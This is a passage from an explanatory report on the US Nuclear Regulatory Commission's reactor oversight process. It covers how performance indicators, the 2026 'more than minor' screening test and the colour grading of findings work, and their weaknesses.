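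But a moderate improvement could produce most of the 86 per cent fall, so the figure does not measure how much safer plants have become. Suppose that scrams occur at random, averaging one a year at each reactor, and that four in a year turn the indicator White. About 1.9 per cent of reactors would be White at any time. If the average falls to one scram every two years, the share drops to about 0.2 per cent. Halving the number of scrams therefore cuts the number of White indicators by about 90 per cent. Actual plants differ from one another, so this is only an illustration.

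The 2006 change of measure also affects the comparison. The NRC (2006) expected some plants to change colour, in some cases from Green to White, only because the index had replaced the older indicators. The earlier period therefore mixes two ways of measuring the same systems.

There is good evidence that several indicators are insensitive. King writes that every indicator worse than Green in the past ten years involved a disturbance to the plant's operation, such as a scram. That implies that the indicators for safety equipment, barriers, drills and radiation produced no White results in that time. The designers anticipated part of this problem. They rejected an indicator for leakage from the containment building partly because plants normally run so far below their licence limits that they would rarely cross a threshold based on those limits. But they kept two coolant indicators of the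 same kind. When they tested the indicator for radioactive releases on 11 sites with poor records, only four came out White.

The designers also based the White thresholds on how plants performed in the 1990s. The thresholds were meant to identify the few worst plants, but as the fleet improved, they identified almost none. An indicator that is nearly always Green can still reveal a severe decline, but it can't distinguish a good plant from a mediocre one.

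Licensees also have some opportunity to influence their own scores, most clearly on the drill indicator. A plant with 13 mistakes in 120 decisions scores 89.2 per cent and is White. If the licensee holds more drills and its staff make 20 further decisions, all correctly, the score rises to 90.7 per cent and the indicator is Green. The NRC considered capping the number of decisions that count, but decided against it because it wants a plant in decline to practise more. It was more worried that a licensee might drill one good team repeatedly, and it added the indicator for staff participation partly to prevent this.

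Unplanned power changes count only if operators begin them within 72 hours of discovering the problem, so a licensee that can safely wait longer can avoid having the change counted. The scram indicator counts unplanned rapid shutdowns, and some industry representatives warned that operators might therefore hesitate to shut a reactor down by hand, which could be more dangerous than delaying a power change. The NRC tested a replacement indicator for six months but kept the original after finding that the replacement would probably miss some scrams.

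Disputes about definitions affect the count too. The NRC's *Archived FAQs* include a case from November 2003 at Salem Unit 2, where operators tripped the reactor after a control rod dropped during testing. The resident inspectors wanted to count this as a scram, but the licensee replied that the reactor was already no longer critical, and the event was not counted. At Oconee Unit 3, in South Carolina, a software error made the power rise unexpectedly in December 2004, and the control system then inserted enough rods to shut the reactor down. This was not counted either, because the definition requires a "rapid" shutdown and the rods had moved at normal speed. Other rulings went against the licensees. Those whose reactors scrammed in the August 2003 blackout had to count the scrams, even though the grid was at fault.

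These cases are too few to explain an 86 per cent fall, and the halving of scrams is strong evidence of real improvement in that area. The long run of Green indicators in the other cornerstones is much weaker evidence, because the thresholds there are easy to meet and licensees have more influence over some of the results.

### Why the NRC dropped the redesign

The NRC has planned to overhaul the indicators more than once. Its *Reactor Oversight Process Enhancement Performance Indicators* described a review of the whole set that was to run through 2020. In 2025 King's staff started again, intending to design indicators that covered more of each cornerstone and then to cut inspection in the areas they covered well.

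The NRC staff gave up the idea of a complete redesign of the indicators shortly after starting, when they met with the industry. Industry representatives told them that the NRC already had access to enough plant data to decide where to inspect without new indicators. The staff concluded that a complete redesign would not bring the expected benefits to either side. They moved on to the inspection programme and left the indicators to be reviewed one at a time from January 2026. As a result, the NRC reduced inspection without first getting the better indicators that were supposed to make up for it.

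In April 2026 NEI, which represents the industry, submitted papers asking the NRC to abolish the indicator for scrams with complications and the mitigating system performance index. Riti (2026), in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, argues against the first on the grounds that complicated scrams already count in the main scram indicator, inspectors already follow up every unplanned scram, and the threshold has no direct basis in risk. The definition is also troublesome, because four of the eight FAQs that licensees had submitted since 2022 concerned this indicator.

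Riti is right about the overlap, but the two indicators can give different results. Two complicated scrams in 8,000 critical hours turn the second indicator White, while the main one stays Green at 1.75. Complicated scrams are also more worrying, because operators have to deal with something else that went wrong. In the NRC's test on past events, the second indicator picked up every scram that the agency had separately judged significant, where there was enough information to tell.

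Abolishing the index would be a larger loss because it is the only indicator that accounts for how much a system matters at a particular plant, and the only one besides the main scram rate that can turn Red. The NRC's *ROP Task Force FAQ/Whitepaper Log* (2026) listed both proposals as under review on 23 April.

### Checking the licensee's figures

Inspectors used to check the indicators under a separate procedure, 71151. King's staff proposed to abolish it. It had produced very few findings, mostly about how licensees checked and reported their data, and very few of the errors had changed an indicator's colour in a way that affected the NRC's response. Inspectors said the work took more time than its importance to safety justified.

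The Commissioners approved the change as part of the wider revision. Benney (2026), in *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting*, gives 1 July 2026 as the date for the new procedures, which spread the checks among other inspections. Under the staff's plan, resident inspectors check some of the data during their daily plant status work and some under the problem-resolution procedure, and emergency preparedness inspectors check the drill figures. Inspectors can now concentrate on the indicators that matter most at each plant.

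Licensees' record of few errors supports a lighter check, but they compiled it knowing that inspectors would examine their figures. A lighter check would also be riskier for some indicators than for others. A scram is easy to notice without a special procedure, but an inspector has to go through logs and drill records to find out whether a pump was out of service longer than the licensee reported, or whether a drill team made its decision in time.

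Nieh called the oversight process "a living program" that the NRC can adjust as trends in plant performance change, according to a law firm's note, Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Some of those trends come from the indicators, so noticing a decline depends partly on figures that the NRC now checks less systematically.

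## Deciding whether an observation counts as a finding

NRC inspectors look for problems that the performance indicators miss. They notice many small faults, most of which never appear in a public report. An observation becomes a finding only if the inspector traces it to a failing by the licensee and shows that the failing is more than minor. In May 2026 the NRC replaced its test for "more than minor" with one that generally requires an actual effect on the plant.

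### From an observation to a performance deficiency

Screening begins with an "issue of concern". The NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026), the manual chapter in force since 18 May, describes this as a well-defined observation, or a collection of them, that may affect safety or security and may need further work. A pump that fails its monthly test is one example.

The inspector then decides whether the issue is a performance deficiency. Under the NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026), the licensee must have failed to meet a requirement or standard, and it must have been reasonable to expect the licensee to foresee and correct the cause and prevent the issue.

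A "standard" can be a rule in the licensee's own procedures or an industry initiative that the licensee has promised to follow, so it need not be a legal requirement. If an inspector sees something that looks unsafe but breaks no requirement or standard, it can't become a finding. The inspector can still take it to managers, who may consider imposing a new requirement under the NRC's "backfit" rules for existing plants.

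The foresight condition excludes faults that the licensee could not reasonably have foreseen. If a pump fails because of a manufacturing flaw that no sensible check would have revealed, the failure is normally not a performance deficiency, however much it raises the risk of an accident. Findings are meant to measure how well the licensee runs the plant, which isn't quite the same as how safe the plant is. The NRC has other ways to deal with such a pump, including new regulations.

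For the same reason, inspectors have to separate the fault from its cause. In an example from the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), a safety pump doesn't work because the licensee failed to write an adequate maintenance procedure. The bad procedure is the deficiency, and the broken pump is its result. Inspectors don't need a full investigation to identify the cause, and they shouldn't trace it back to a general weakness in the organisation. They record that kind of weakness under the cross-cutting areas.

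The NRC can stop pursuing an issue if it is unclear whether a requirement applies, settling the question would take a lot of work, and the issue would be Green at most. In the NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2023), this option covered only questions about a plant's licensing basis, meaning the requirements and commitments that apply to that plant. It now also covers unclear points about the plant's design basis and the licensee's own standards. Once direct inspection is over, managers must review open issues every week and decide whether to continue. The NRC does not want inspectors to use this option merely because a licensee disagrees with them. The option saves effort on obscure disputes, but some issues will be dropped before anyone has established whether the licensee did anything wrong.

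### Violations that go to traditional enforcement

A false record may not raise a plant's core damage frequency, but the NRC needs records it can trust to oversee the licensee. It therefore uses a separate process, called traditional enforcement, for violations that are wilful, impede its work or have actual safety consequences. Failing to report an event or to get approval for a change impedes its work. A radiation release above the legal limit is an actual consequence. The NRC gives these violations a severity level, of which Level IV is the lowest above minor, instead of a colour. It can also impose a fine.

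Inspectors can suspect that a violation was wilful, but they can't decide that it was. The NRC's Office of Investigations establishes the facts, and the agency's lawyers make the legal decision.

One event can involve both routes. Suppose a technician skips a pump test but records it as done. The false record falls under traditional enforcement, while the missed test may be a performance deficiency. Under the 2023 directions, inspectors screened the two separately, so the licensee could receive both a severity level and a finding. Since May 2026, the NRC has by default pursued only traditional enforcement if the finding would be Green or minor. If the finding might be worse than Green, a panel of NRC managers decides whether to pursue one route or both.

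The violation still goes on the record, so the public loses fairly little. But without a separate finding, inspectors have no opportunity to assign a cross-cutting area to its cause.

### The old test: three questions and a book of examples

Until May 2026, inspectors judged a performance deficiency to be more than minor if it could reasonably be viewed as a precursor to a significant event, could lead to a more significant safety concern if left uncorrected, or adversely affected a cornerstone's objective.

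Inspectors compared each case with the NRC's *Examples of Minor Issues* (2023), which described when a failing was minor and when it was not. In one example, a pump vibrates at 0.324 inches per second during a test. This is within the acceptance limit of 0.325 but above the licensee's own limit of 0.320, so the licensee must now test the pump every nine months instead of every 18. The licensee overlooks the result. If someone notices within nine months, the deficiency is minor. If nobody does, it is more than minor, because the licensee has missed an extra test of a pump that was getting worse. The pump passes its tests throughout, but the NRC told inspectors explicitly that a deficiency could count as a finding even if the equipment was still operable.

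King's staff thought the three questions were too vague. The NRC's *Summary of the Staff's Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria*, an attachment to King's paper, points out that the directions never defined phrases such as "potential to lead to a more significant safety concern". The complaint is reasonable, since almost any fault might lead to something worse if the licensee ignored it long enough.

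### The new test: actual impact

The NRC has abolished the three questions and the book of examples. Inspectors now use the same procedures to decide whether a deficiency is minor and to grade findings. Under the NRC's *Initial Characterization of Performance Deficiencies* (2026), the inspector describes the facts without hypothetical failures, identifies the cornerstone affected, and answers a series of yes-or-no questions to find the right appendix. The inspector then uses the criteria there to classify the deficiency as minor, Green or in need of further evaluation.

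King's paper gave the following outline of what "actual impact" would mean.

| Cornerstone | What makes a deficiency more than minor |
|---|---|
| Initiating events | An actual effect on the plant's stability, such as an unplanned scram |
| Mitigating systems and barrier integrity | Equipment or a barrier that is inoperable or unavailable, including because of a design error |
| Emergency preparedness | An effect on the emergency planning functions that matter most to risk |
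| Occupational and public radiation safety | An uncontrolled exposure or release, a breach of a limit, a realistic potential for overexposure, or the failure of a protective measure |
| Security | An effect on the licensee's ability to respond to an attack, or a serious weakness in access control |

Most of the detailed criteria took effect on 18 May 2026. The NRC added the criteria for workers' radiation exposure on 3 August, in *Change Notice 26-035* (2026), and those for public exposure on 7 August, in *Change Notice 26-036* (2026).

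"Actual" here does not require an accident or injury. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a deficiency that degrades flood protection for more than 24 hours but less than 14 days is Green, whether or not there is a flood. But the new test drops the general question of what might happen if the licensee did not fix the fault.

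### Two design errors under both tests

Suppose an emergency pump must deliver 1,000 gallons a minute. An engineer used the wrong pipe length in a calculation, so the licensee believes that the pump can deliver 1,200. The licensee's design rules call for at least 1,100, to leave a margin. (All these figures are invented.)

In the first case, the pump can really deliver 1,060 gallons, so it is still operable but has lost most of its margin. The old book of examples included a similar error, a wrong pipe length in a calculation for a cooling-water tank. That error was minor if the remaining margin easily made up for it, but more than minor if it raised reasonable doubt about the equipment and the licensee had to revise the calculation or rework the modification, even if the equipment turned out to be operable. One sign of reasonable doubt was a remaining margin outside the licensee's design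 criteria. At 1,060 gallons the pump does not meet those criteria, so the inspector would probably have written a Green finding.

Morgan Lewis reports that, under the new test, a deficiency is minor if the system remained operable and could do what the risk model assumes without relying on repairs, compensatory measures, revised procedures or reanalysis. If it needed any of these, the deficiency is Green. A pump deficiency is therefore Green if the licensee had to redo its analysis to show that the pump still works.

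If the pump can deliver only 940 gallons, it is inoperable, and the deficiency is more than minor under both tests. The inspector then has to determine whether the deficiency is Green or something worse.

| What the pump can deliver | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,060 gallons, as existing test records show | Green | Minor |
| 1,060 gallons, as only a new analysis can show | Green | Green |
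| 940 gallons | Green or worse | Green or worse |

The first two rows describe the same pump with the same error. The distinction makes some sense, because a licensee that needs a new analysis did not know whether its pump would work. But it isn't clear how much recalculation counts as "reanalysis", or whether correcting one pipe length and rerunning the original calculation would qualify.

Whether equipment is operable is also partly a matter of judgement, and the licensee decides first. Under the new test, that decision will more often determine whether there is a finding, so licensees have more reason to argue that equipment is operable, and resident inspectors have more reason to check that decision.

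### Evidence that inspectors applied the old test unevenly

The best-known evidence comes from Congress's auditors, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013), report number GAO-13-743, examined differences between the NRC's four regions and noted how far oversight depended on the staff's professional judgement. The comparison covered what the NRC (2013) called "non-escalated" findings and violations, the less serious ones. Occupational Health & Safety's *Report Finds Inconsistency in U.S. Nuclear Plants' Safety* (2013) gives the totals per reactor:

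| NRC region | Reactors | Violations per reactor |
|---|---|---|
| West | 21 | 152.6 |
| Midwest | 24 | 131.2 |
| Northeast | 26 | 96.8 |
| Southeast | 33 | 57.1 |

The figures cover 2000 to 2012, according to an Associated Press story excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Nuclear Power Plants*. A reactor in the West therefore received about 12 a year, and one in the Southeast received between four and five.

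These totals alone can't show that inspectors were inconsistent, because western plants might have had more problems. CBS News reported that NRC staff offered several explanations, including differences in reactor age. The agency acknowledged the gap but defended its assessments as objective.

King reports that the gap between regions in the number of Green findings peaked in 2013. In 2015 the NRC gave inspectors guidance and training on the more-than-minor threshold. Green findings then fell and the gap narrowed. Training inspectors does not change the condition of the plants, so at least part of the gap probably came from differences in how inspectors applied the threshold. However, King calls the training one of many reasons for the fall, and the NRC also revised its backfit process in 2017 and its book of examples in 2019.

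A comparison of two types of Green finding supports the same conclusion. Some findings are "self-revealed", because an obvious event such as a scram or a burst pipe exposes the problem. Others are found only because an NRC inspector notices them. Self-revealed findings fell by 25 to 50 per cent over about 20 years, depending on which years King's staff compared. Inspector-identified findings fell much more steeply from 2015 to 2020 and then rose more from 2021 to 2024. If changes at the plants had been the main cause, the two types should have changed by more similar amounts.

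The pandemic explains some of this. It disrupted inspections in 2020, when findings were at their lowest, and King attributes the later rise to the recovery. But the decline began in 2015, before the pandemic. King's staff decided that Green findings were a less reliable guide to plant performance than scrams or more serious findings, and gave them less weight when proposing the inspection cuts.

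The staff also doubted that the improvement in consistency would last. The NRC had given the training only once, and its effect was fading as inspectors left. The problem continued to come up in surveys and evaluations between 2015 and 2023.

King's proposal combined more precise criteria with a higher threshold. The evidence of inconsistency supports making the criteria more precise, but it doesn't show that the threshold had to rise. The NRC could have repeated the training, or written precise criteria at the old level. The vibration example shows that precise criteria can have a low threshold. It was precise to a thousandth of an inch per second and set a deadline in months, yet it could produce a finding about a pump that still worked.

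### The case for a higher threshold, and its costs

The staff argued separately that the threshold itself should change because Green covered too wide a range of problems. A calculation error with no effect on equipment and an error that made the same equipment inoperable could both be Green, so the public could not tell them apart. Under the new test, a Green finding should usually mean that something stopped working or needed extra measures to keep working.

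The staff also looked at five other federal agencies, including those responsible for aviation, workplace safety and the environment. These agencies generally reserve formal enforcement for serious, wilful or repeated violations and handle lesser ones informally. But some of the informal tools King lists, such as warning letters and observation forms, leave a written record, whereas the NRC does not routinely describe minor violations in its inspection reports.

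Licensees must still correct every violation, including minor ones, and the NRC can take stronger action if they don't. This safeguard depends on someone checking that the corrections are made. Critics already had doubts in 2013, when far more of these problems appeared in public reports. Phillip Musegaas of the environmental group Riverkeeper told CBS News that the NRC's tracking of corrections was "completely ineffectual", and Lochbaum warned that tolerating minor problems makes major ones more likely.

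The staff responded by adding a list to the public inspection reports. Inspectors can use it to record the reference number of a noteworthy corrective action document and briefly describe the problem, so that a later inspector can check the repair. This should preserve some of the information that the public would otherwise have lost. But the entries are optional and are not assigned a colour, so they will be a poor substitute for counts of findings.

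King's staff acknowledged that publishing fewer findings could also reduce public confidence in the inspections and make inspectors' work seem less valuable. Requiring an actual impact could make it harder to track repeated failures and shrinking margins, especially if a licensee quickly restores equipment without fixing the cause. Small findings also help the NRC notice when a licensee's staff are becoming careless. King's staff expected the number of Green findings to fall but did not estimate by how much.

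The staff concluded that oversight would remain adequate, and gave four reasons: a yearly engineering inspection, continued attention to how licensees fix problems, the resident inspectors, and the unchanged list of areas to inspect. The first safeguard is now much weaker than the staff assumed, because the Commissioners approved the higher threshold but not the yearly inspection. Weaver, who voted for the new test, repeated the staff's view that it would not make oversight less effective, but that view depended partly on the inspection being yearly.

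The NRC aims to review the revised programme by December 2028. It will have to rely mainly on evidence other than the number of Green findings, because the new threshold should reduce that number after May 2026 even if the plants don't change.

### Objections inside the NRC and the review board

At least one objection to the new test came from within the agency. NRC employees can file a "non-concurrence", a formal disagreement with a document before the agency issues it. King's paper lists one about the more-than-minor test, NCP-2025-006, but the NRC has not made the objection or its response public. The paper's sign-off sheet also has "non-concur" beside the name of the official who reviewed it for Region III, the Midwestern office, in October 2025.

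The staff changed the proposal in response to comments from colleagues. They widened the criteria for safety equipment to include all inoperable equipment. They also allowed inspectors, with approval from headquarters, to document a problem as a finding even if it doesn't meet the ordinary criteria, as long as it is new, keeps recurring or uses up a great deal of safety margin. The public papers don't show whether the non-concurrence prompted any of these changes.

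Disagreements over individual cases now go to an Inspection Finding Review Board. The NRC's *Inspection Finding Review Board* (2024) tasked the board with getting regional staff and managers to agree on the deficiency and planning the work on findings that did not at first appear to be Green. Since May 2026, the NRC has also had to convene the board when staff want to depart from a screening result, for example if they think a minor deficiency should be Green. The director of the Division of Reactor Oversight, at headquarters, must then approve the change. A separate forum can replace the board for complicated security findings.

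Because one director approves every exception, the regions' decisions should differ less than they did before 2015. But an inspector who believes that a pump's shrinking margin deserves a finding, despite a result of "minor", has to persuade colleagues, managers and a director in another office. Accepting the result requires no board, so some inspectors will probably decide that a borderline case isn't worth the effort.

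## Assigning a colour: the significance determination process

Once a performance deficiency counts as a finding, NRC staff decide how serious it is. For most reactor faults, they estimate how much the deficiency added to the chance of an accident. For emergency preparedness, radiation and security, they follow written rules instead. Inspectors can normally settle a Green finding by answering screening questions. A finding that may be more serious goes to a risk analyst and then to a panel of managers, and the licensee can argue its case before the colour becomes final.

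The rules are in Manual Chapter 0609 and its appendices. The NRC reissued most of them on 30 April 2026 in a package of 25 documents, listed in its *Inspection Manual Change Notice ADVANCE SDP* (2026), and the main chapter took effect on 18 May. According to the NRC, moving the more-than-minor test into Chapter 0609 affected only the line between minor and Green. The risk thresholds for the higher colours stayed the same. But in May and August the NRC also revised the rules for emergency preparedness and radiation safety, and some radiation findings that could once have been White or worse are now Green.

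### The risk thresholds

According to the NRC's basis document, critics complained in the late 1990s that the agency graded problems by their "regulatory significance" rather than their risk. The designers of the new process wanted a common scale based on risk, so they chose the increase in a plant's core damage frequency and, as a second measure, the increase in its large early release frequency. A large early release is an accident in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before the authorities can protect people nearby.

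The table gives both scales in accidents per million years of operation, with the NRC's description of each colour in shortened form.

| Colour | Added core damage frequency | Added large early release frequency | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 | Up to 0.1 | Cornerstone objectives fully met |
| White | Over 1, up to 10 | Over 0.1, up to 1 | Objectives met, with a minimal loss of safety margin |
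| Yellow | Over 10, up to 100 | Over 1, up to 10 | Objectives met, with a significant loss of margin |
| Red | Over 100 | Over 10 | Possibly an unacceptable loss of margin |

The NRC acknowledges that even a plant with a Red finding may have kept enough safety margin to protect the public from undue danger.

The release thresholds are ten times stricter than the core damage thresholds, so they can give a finding a worse colour only if more than a tenth of the added core damage accidents would also cause a large early release. They matter most for faults in the containment building. Such a fault may not make core damage more likely, but it makes the consequences worse.

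Both measures come from Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC uses to judge changes licensees propose to their plants, according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021). Under that guide, an increase of less than one core damage accident per million years counts as very small, and the agency would not normally consider a change that added more than ten per million years. The White and Yellow thresholds match these two figures, and the Red threshold is ten times the Yellow one.

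### How the length of a fault affects its colour

A fault that lasts an hour adds less risk than the same fault lasting a year. Analysts therefore multiply the increase in core damage frequency by the share of the year for which the fault existed:

added core damage frequency = (frequency with the fault − normal frequency) × days of exposure ÷ 365.

The NRC writes this as a weighted average of the two frequencies, minus the normal one. (Its 2021 text prints the same fraction of the year beside both frequencies, which must be a slip, because the normal frequency applies to the rest of the year.)

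In this invented example, a plant's normal core damage frequency is 20 accidents per million years. A fault in an emergency generator raises it to 80 per million years for as long as the fault lasts, an increase of 60.

| Length of the fault | Calculation | Added accidents per million years | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 60 × 5 ÷ 365 | 0.8 | Green |
| 30 days | 60 × 30 ÷ 365 | 4.9 | White |
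| 90 days | 60 × 90 ÷ 365 | 14.8 | Yellow |

The fault is rated White if it lasts just over six days and Yellow if it lasts about 61. It wouldn't be rated Red even if it lasted the whole year, because the result would be 60, which is below the Red threshold.

If 30 per cent of the added accidents also caused a large early release, the five-day fault would add 0.25 such releases per million years, which would make it White instead of Green. The 30-day fault would add about 1.5, which would make it Yellow instead of White. The 90-day fault would stay Yellow.

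Exposure time is the period in which the equipment could not do what the risk model assumes, including time spent on repairs. It can differ from the time the equipment was inoperable under the plant's licence. If the generator passed a test in March and failed one in June, it may be unclear when it stopped working. An analyst who assumes it stopped working straight after the March test gets 90 days and a Yellow finding. One who assumes it stopped halfway between the tests gets 45 days, or 7.4 accidents per million years, and a White finding.

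The calculation leaves out unlucky coincidences. If a second generator was out for planned maintenance during the same month, analysts do not add that outage to the finding. They use the average maintenance time already in the model, because the licensee did nothing wrong by doing the maintenance. A colour therefore measures the effect of the licensee's failing, which may be much less than the danger the plant was actually in.

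Analysts use a different method when the deficiency caused an actual event, such as a loss of outside power. They set the frequency of that event to 1 and those of all other initiating events to 0, and they model any safety equipment that failed during the event as failed. The result is a conditional core damage probability, which the NRC also uses when it decides whether to send a special inspection team.

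### Screening, risk analysis and the review panel

The inspector begins with the screening questions in the appendix that fits the finding. Separate appendices cover faults at a running reactor, faults during a shutdown, fires, containment, steam generator tubes and several other subjects. The questions should lead to a Green rating only if the NRC can be highly confident that the finding's risk is very low. If the answers suggest the finding is more serious, managers consider convening the Inspection Finding Review Board. The board's chair then tells the licensee's senior managers that a review is under way and speaks for the NRC in all later dealings with them about the finding.

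A senior reactor analyst does the detailed risk evaluation, using the NRC's own computer model of the plant. These analysts are experienced inspectors who have spent another 18 to 24 months learning risk analysis. The NRC generally limits use of the models to them because other staff tend to treat the models as a "black box", relying on the results without knowing where they came from. A handbook sets out standard methods, but analysts may depart from it for an unusual fault if they record why.

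A second analyst with at least as much expertise then reviews the work, under the NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026). The reviewer should have at least five working days to check the main assumptions, the treatment of uncertainty and the consistency with similar past cases, and no further review of this kind is needed.

The evaluation then goes to the Significance and Enforcement Review Panel, which has four voting members:

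- a manager from the regional or other office that made the finding, who leads the case;
- a manager from the Division of Reactor Oversight;
- a manager from the headquarters division with the relevant technical expertise; and
- a manager from the Office of Enforcement.

The panel reviews the colour and any violation of NRC rules. Its decisions require consensus, meaning that every voting member at least generally accepts the result, even if it isn't anyone's first choice. The member from the Division of Reactor Oversight judges whether the panel has reached consensus. If it hasn't, the members write one-page statements of their positions and normally meet again within two weeks. If they still can't agree, the case goes to their deputy office directors and the deputy regional administrator, and if necessary to the heads of the offices.

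The panel's members can approve a proposed White finding by email if they all agree and the case is neither novel nor technically complicated. They have to meet to consider a Yellow or Red one. If the panel decides on Green, the matter ends there. It can also issue a preliminary grade of "greater than Green", without naming a colour, when the staff lack important information and the colour could vary across several thresholds depending on what they assume.

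### The licensee's reply, the final letter and the appeal

The NRC next sends the licensee a preliminary letter with the proposed colour and the reasons for it. The licensee can reply in writing or ask for a regulatory conference, a meeting where it can dispute the analysis. It should tell the agency which it wants within 10 days, and should complete its response within 40 days of receiving the letter.

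Since May 2026 the NRC has also been able to hold a "choice call" before it writes the preliminary letter, as Morgan Lewis notes. The manager in charge calls the licensee and explains that the agency needs no further information. If the licensee doesn't want to contest the finding, the NRC goes straight to the final letter. This saves time on findings that nobody disputes, although the public sees no preliminary decision.

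At a conference, NRC staff explain their assumptions and methods, and the licensee explains where it disagrees. The licensee should submit its technical material at least seven days beforehand. The public can watch but not take part, though conferences on security findings are closed. NRC analysts talk often with the licensee's staff before the preliminary letter, but once the agency publishes its preliminary grade, the licensee has to put new arguments on the official record or make them at the conference.

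If the licensee declines to respond, a preliminary White, Yellow or Red grade becomes final and the licensee loses its right to appeal. A finding marked only "greater than Green" must go back to the panel for a colour. If the licensee responds, NRC staff review its response. The NRC's procedure is inconsistent about the next step. Under one passage, the panel approves any proposed change to the preliminary grade, but under another, a second panel meeting is optional if the staff propose to lower the finding to Green.

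If the NRC rejected any arguments, the final letter explains why. Headquarters must agree to the letter for every Yellow or Red finding. A licensee that contested the grade can appeal, but only if it meets the conditions in a separate procedure. The NRC's *Table of Contents* (2026) for its manual shows that this procedure, dated 22 November 2024, was still current in July 2026. Chapter 0609 provides no appeal for anyone who thinks a colour is too low.

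The NRC aims to issue every final determination within 255 days of identifying the problem, though it accepts that some complex or especially serious findings will take longer. The target has been in the chapter since November 2020, and the NRC kept it in the version that took effect in May 2026.

### Radiation findings

The NRC can compare a radiation dose directly with a legal limit, so it does not need an accident model to grade one. The NRC's *Occupational Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* (2026), in force since 3 August, contains a short flow chart for grading findings about workers' doses. A finding is Green if no worker's dose exceeded the limit; otherwise, its colour depends mainly on the size of the excess.

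| Worker's dose | Colour |
|---|---|
| Within the limit | Green |
| Over the limit, up to 2 times | White, or Yellow if the exposure was in a "very high radiation area" |
| Over 2 times, up to 5 times | Yellow |
| Over 5 times | Red |

A skin dose from a single radioactive particle is rated less severely, as White up to five times the limit and Yellow above that.

The August revision removed two other grounds for assigning a colour worse than Green. One was a "substantial potential for overexposure", meaning that a worker stayed within the limit only by chance. The other was a failure that compromised the licensee's ability to measure doses. The NRC now uses both only to decide whether a deficiency is more than minor. It also stopped grading failures to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, citing its response to Executive Order 14300.

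In one of the NRC's own examples, a worker in a fuel transfer canal picks up a piece of radioactive debris, against instructions. The dose stays within the limit, but other pieces in the same area were more radioactive, and nothing would have stopped the worker from picking up one of those. The agency still writes of such cases that "No credit is given for luck." That remains true of the decision to record a finding, but luck now affects the colour, which is Green if the worker was lucky and at least White otherwise.

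A grade above Green for workers' radiation exposure now depends on what actually happened, whereas the NRC grades reactor faults by calculating what might have happened. A broken emergency generator, for example, can be Yellow even if the plant never needed it.

The NRC's *Public Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* (2026), which took effect on 7 August, covers findings about radiation exposure of the public. For releases from the plant, a dose above 25 millirem but within the public limit, normally 100 millirem a year, is Green. A dose above the limit is White up to five times the limit, Yellow up to ten times, and Red beyond that. Inspectors use the best estimate of the dose a real person received. If a licensee exceeded the limit only in a calculation for a hypothetical person, the finding can be Green.

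The public rules also cover the transport of radioactive material, where a finding can be White even if nobody receives a dose. Shipping material in an ordinary package when it needed the stronger "Type B" kind is White even if the journey goes smoothly, and Yellow or Red if the quantity is large enough. According to a draft of the NRC's technical basis, grades in this cornerstone can be higher than the radiation risk alone would justify, because the agency and outside groups recognised that people care whether a licensee keeps control of even tiny amounts of radioactive material. A White finding in this cornerstone therefore doesn't represent the same level of risk as a White finding for a faulty pump.

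### Emergency preparedness and security findings

When NRC inspectors grade emergency preparedness, they assume that an accident has happened (a probability of 1), because an emergency plan is for when everything else has failed. If they took the chance of an accident into account, almost any fault in a plan would be Green, because the accidents that call for the plan are so rare.

Federal rules set 16 emergency planning standards. Under the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026), in force since 18 May, four of them matter most to public risk: classifying the emergency, notifying the authorities, estimating radiation doses and recommending protective action for people outside the plant. The NRC treats two more, staffing and emergency facilities, as risk-significant because the others rely on them. Failings under the remaining ten do not normally rise above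 Green unless they occur in a real emergency.

Inspectors then decide whether the licensee had lost the ability to perform a function or could still have performed it, but less well. Suppose a licensee can detect a radioactive release from a monitor or by testing a sample, and the monitor's alarm level is set wrong. Staff could still have declared an emergency from the sample, but later than they should have, so inspectors may treat the function as degraded rather than lost. If a staff shortage or a fault in the emergency facilities affects one of the four main functions, the finding may be White if the function is degraded and Yellow if it is lost.

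Inspectors must consider anything already in place that would have reduced the harm, such as a backup named in the emergency plan. They can also give credit for a stopgap that the licensee arranged after discovering the problem, if it would probably have let staff perform the function until the permanent repair was made.

In a real emergency, the grade depends on how serious the emergency was and which function failed. If a licensee declares a more serious emergency than the facts justify, the finding is at least Green. It may be White if officials then tell people to stay indoors or close schools early, and Yellow if they evacuate the public. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) describes the May revision, which replaced a version from 2015, as a new baseline for these rules, intended to clarify the grades and make them more consistent.

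Less of the security process is public. The NRC's *Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (9 July 2026) covers whether a site can defend itself against the "design basis threat", the attack that its guards and barriers must be able to defeat. For a weakness in computer security, inspectors consider how a specified attack exploiting that weakness could affect safety, security or emergency functions. For lost nuclear material, they first consider whether it was fuel. They are not allowed to combine several deficiencies into a single, more serious finding. If one deficiency has several examples, the worst one determines the grade.

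The NRC's *Change Notice 26-021* (2026) lifted the restriction on the cybersecurity rules in May, but the rules for mock attacks remain closed to the public. Notices of conferences on security findings reveal only that the preliminary grade is greater than Green. This secrecy is a reasonable precaution against helping an attacker, but it means outsiders cannot check whether the grade was right.

### Appendix M and qualitative judgement

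Some findings don't fit any of these methods. A crack may have weakened a component by an amount that nobody can estimate, or the risk model may not include the hazard. The NRC grades such findings under Appendix M, a procedure that uses qualitative as well as quantitative evidence. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* describes these as exceptional situations.

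NRC staff may use Appendix M if no suitable grading tool exists or if they can't work out the figures that a tool needs. The review panel must confirm that the deficiency is more than minor. It must also normally approve the use of the appendix in advance, at a planning meeting, unless the rules for that type of finding already require it. Staff then weigh several kinds of evidence. The NRC's *Appendix M* (2012) included how badly the equipment had deteriorated, how long the problem lasted, whether the licensee had missed chances to find it, and how likely the licensee's staff were to recover from it.

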